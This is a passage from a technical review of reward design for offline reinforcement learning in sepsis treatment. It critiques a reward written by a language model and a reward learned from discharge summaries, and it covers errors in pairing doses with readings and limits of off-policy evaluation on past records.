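points. The lowest vasopressor level costs 0.0625 points an hour. Three hours of it at the start cost 0.19, more than a complete recovery can earn. An agent that truly maximised this reward would leave patients in shock almost untreated. (The printed code leaves one variable undefined, so the calculation uses only its upper limit for the potential, and the reward that Xu and colleagues finally used may have other constants.)

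The reward also has no penalty for death. If a patient dies after 10 hours with a potential of 0.3 before the decay, the agent earns 0.23 points, more than the 0.17 it earns for the complete recovery at hour 72. For a similar reason, Fox and colleagues had to add a penalty for ending an episode. Here the designers could restore the survival reward or give death a strongly negative potential.

Xu and colleagues also present the reward as a way to maximise physiological gain within a limit on treatment. Their proof sums the reward over an infinite stay, so the final potential vanishes and the gain equals $-\Phi(s_0,0)$ whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore optimise only the treatment penalty.

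### How medR performed

Xu and colleagues trained an agent on 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. They used batch-constrained Q-learning, one of the offline methods from the insulin studies. The trained agent did not stop treating patients, but the method kept it close to the recorded treatment, which probably hid the weakness of the reward. The table compares rewards for sepsis. The estimated values come from the records, and higher is better.

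| Reward | Estimated value (95% interval) | Same action as clinicians, among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own policy | −54.50 (−55.49 to −53.51) | – |
| Survival or death only | −45.34 (−46.53 to −44.02) | 25.4% |
| Change in SOFA only | −13.12 (−14.03 to −12.24) | 27.5% |
| Intermediate and final rewards | −17.73 (−18.93 to −16.63) | 27.5% |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.37 (−13.12 to −11.63) | 27.7% |

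Xu and colleagues report this as a 77.3% improvement on clinicians. By the same calculation, the simple SOFA reward improves on clinicians by 75.9%, and its interval overlaps with medR's. The agreement rates are also too close to distinguish the two.

The scale is also a problem, because Xu and colleagues compared all the policies using a reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated. A value of −12.37 therefore means that a policy would do well under that reward, but it doesn't estimate how many patients would live.

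Xu and colleagues also tested medR on two other tasks. For ventilator settings (2,168 patients), it had a clearer lead, scoring −18.42 or −18.96 depending on the language model, compared with −24.30 for the best hand-written reward. For dialysis (857 patients), the intervals were so wide that the ranking means little. They report that medR's policies recommended lower doses than policies trained on the hand-written rewards. That fits the penalty for treatment, but it doesn't show that the lower doses were safer.

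### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, take the reward from what doctors wrote about their patients. In their framework, CN-PR, a language model reads each discharge summary and gives the hospital stay a quality score:

| Score | Course of the stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid, possibly avoidable decline |
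| 2 | Death after a long or irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rates from 0 to 1 how much each summary reveals about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

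A neural network then learns a reward for each state and action. For two stays $i$ and $j$ with scores $y_i>y_j$, training reduces

$$w_{ij}\log\Big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of rewards over stay $i$. The loss shrinks as the better stay's total rises above the worse one's by more than the margin $m_{ij}$, which grows with the difference in scores. The weight $w_{ij}$ is that difference multiplied by the two relevance ratings. A stay with a score of 5 and one with a score of 2, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, have a weight of 2.16. Two stays one point apart with ratings of 0.5 have a weight of 0.25, so they influence the reward much less.

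The scale now contains the numbers that designers used to put in the reward. Moving from death after a long illness to survival with severe damage counts as one point, as does moving from partial to good recovery. A reward for survival alone gives 200 points for the first step and none for the second. Some patients would weigh these steps differently from either the scale or the survival reward.

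Tan and colleagues used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV and trained every agent with conservative Q-learning and the same settings, so that only the reward differed. They also checked how each reward's total for a stay correlated with what happened to the patient:

| Reward | Death | Days free of organ support in the first week | Fluid given | Vasopressor given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
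| Survival or death only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| CN-PR with shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The learned reward reflects recovery better and death slightly less well. For patients with SOFA below 5, it gives fewer points for higher doses. For those above 15, it gives more points for moderate treatment than for very little.

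Caution is not an explicit goal of CN-PR, because its scoring instructions favor good recovery, not small doses. Sicker patients get more drugs and have summaries that describe worse recoveries, so a network trained only to rank stays can learn to associate drugs with poor recovery. It would then penalize treatment even if the treatment helped. Accounting for the patient's readings reduces this bias, but doctors also respond to things that the 48 recorded variables leave out, so more records of the same kind would not remove it.

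The variables also don't include the previous vasopressor dose, and a discharge summary is unlikely to mention an abrupt dose change that did no lasting harm. CN-PR therefore has little chance of learning to avoid the jumps that worried Jia and colleagues.

### Doses paired with the wrong readings

All these comparisons depend on pairing each dose with the readings the clinician had when choosing it. In 2026 Shengpu Tang and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that most studies get this wrong. According to Emory University, where Tang works, the error appears in 80% of the papers the team examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, including the team's own earlier work.

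Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 until 09:00. A nurse starts a vasopressor at 08:30, and from 09:00 the pressure is 75.

| Window | Average blood pressure | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 55 | None |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70 | Started at 08:30 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 75 | Continued |

Many studies pair the readings and doses from the same time window. If a nurse gives a vasopressor for a blood pressure of 55 and the pressure then rises, the window's average might be 70, and the agent is trained as if the nurse had treated a pressure of 70. The average already includes the drug's effect, so the state contains information from after the decision. This is label leakage, as with the gait agent's countdown. Pairing each window's readings with the dose in the next window corrects it.

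According to Emory University, agents with this error would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations, these agents did not change mortality, whereas correcting the error reduced it by 8 to 10%. The university doesn't specify whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. At a death rate of 13%, a relative reduction of 10% would save about one patient in 77, while a reduction of 10 percentage points would save one in ten.

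The error also undermines earlier comparisons of rewards, because it may not affect all rewards equally. In the example, the vasopressor raised the average pressure from 55 to 70. With the wrong pairing, an intermediate reward for blood pressure credits the drug only with the later rise from 70 to 75, a third of the real effect. A reward given only for survival doesn't lose this credit, although its states are still wrong. A reward that penalizes each dose is distorted most, because the drug seems to do less but the penalty stays the same. Correcting the data could therefore change which reward performs best.

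Tan and colleagues summarise each four-hour window using the procedures of the AI Clinician and a related early agent, so their comparison may contain the error. Xu and colleagues use one-hour windows, which shortens the overlap, but norepinephrine acts within minutes, so an hour is still long enough to hide much of its effect.

Fixed windows cause problems even when the pairing is right. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found in a simulated trial that agents trained on regular windows adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied, as it does in a hospital. Evaluation on records with the same regular windows could not reveal this problem.

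*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the length of the time step, which affects how heavily delayed rewards are discounted. These rewards can therefore have quite different weights in two studies with the same discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, a point received one day later is worth 0.94 now if steps last four hours and 0.79 if they last one hour.

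### What past records cannot settle

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy would do from records of patients whom somebody else treated. Xu and colleagues use weighted importance sampling, a common method. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

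$G_i$ is patient $i$'s total discounted reward and $\beta$ is the estimated probability that clinicians would choose the recorded action. (The method is not unbiased, as Xu and colleagues call it, but its bias shrinks as the sample grows.)

The longer the stay, the fewer patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout. If a policy chose the clinicians' action in 90% of hours, and each hour were independent, only 0.05% of patients would match it for all 72 hours. Xu and colleagues tested on a tenth of their 7,501 patients, so they would expect fewer than one match. In practice, more patients match because agreement in one hour makes agreement in the next more likely, and researchers can also let the policy choose other actions with some probability. But the result may still depend on a few patients, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

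As with the Medicaid agent, the estimate also can't correct for factors missing from the records, so a low-dose policy may seem to save lives only because healthier patients tended to receive low doses.

Tan and colleagues measure how far each patient's treatment was from the policy's recommendations and relate this distance to outcomes, adjusting for the patient's condition at the start. They avoid estimating a value because they consider it ill-posed to compare policies directly when each has learned from a different reward. For CN-PR, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. The association with death was about as strong as for the other rewards.

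A policy that never treats anybody would do well on this test. Its distance from the clinicians would be the size of the doses they gave. Patients who got worse after the first day would have high doses, large distances and bad outcomes, and adjusting for their initial condition would not remove the pattern. The policy would look best on treatment burden, where Tan and colleagues found their largest differences, because distance and burden would be almost the same number. They included a random policy as a check, and it showed only weak associations, but a policy of no treatment would have been a harder test. They repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam with similar but weaker results, which shows that the pattern is stable but does not establish its cause.

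Raghu et al. and Jia et al. used a simpler version of the same argument when they showed that mortality was lowest where the agent's doses matched the clinicians'. Raghu et al. found this pattern in patients with medium SOFA scores but not in those with high scores, who most need a good policy. They also estimated their policy's value but warned that the estimate might be unreliable.

Other researchers have responded to these difficulties in different ways. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) checks its sepsis policies against clinical knowledge instead of ranking them by a numerical score. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, infer a reward from causes of death and treatment guidelines, and propose another estimator. Better estimators may reduce statistical error, but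 someone still has to choose the reward that defines a good result, and even a perfect estimate won't account for abrupt changes if that reward doesn't.

A simulator lets researchers run each policy and count the harm directly. *EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, introduces a simulator for long-term care and uses it to test five offline learning methods and four ways of evaluating them. But simulated patients respond to drugs as their designers assumed they would. Tan and colleagues suggest silent deployment as a further step, in which an agent makes recommendations for real patients but nobody acts on them. This would show how often each reward leads the agent to recommend an abrupt change in dose, but not how that change would affect the patient.
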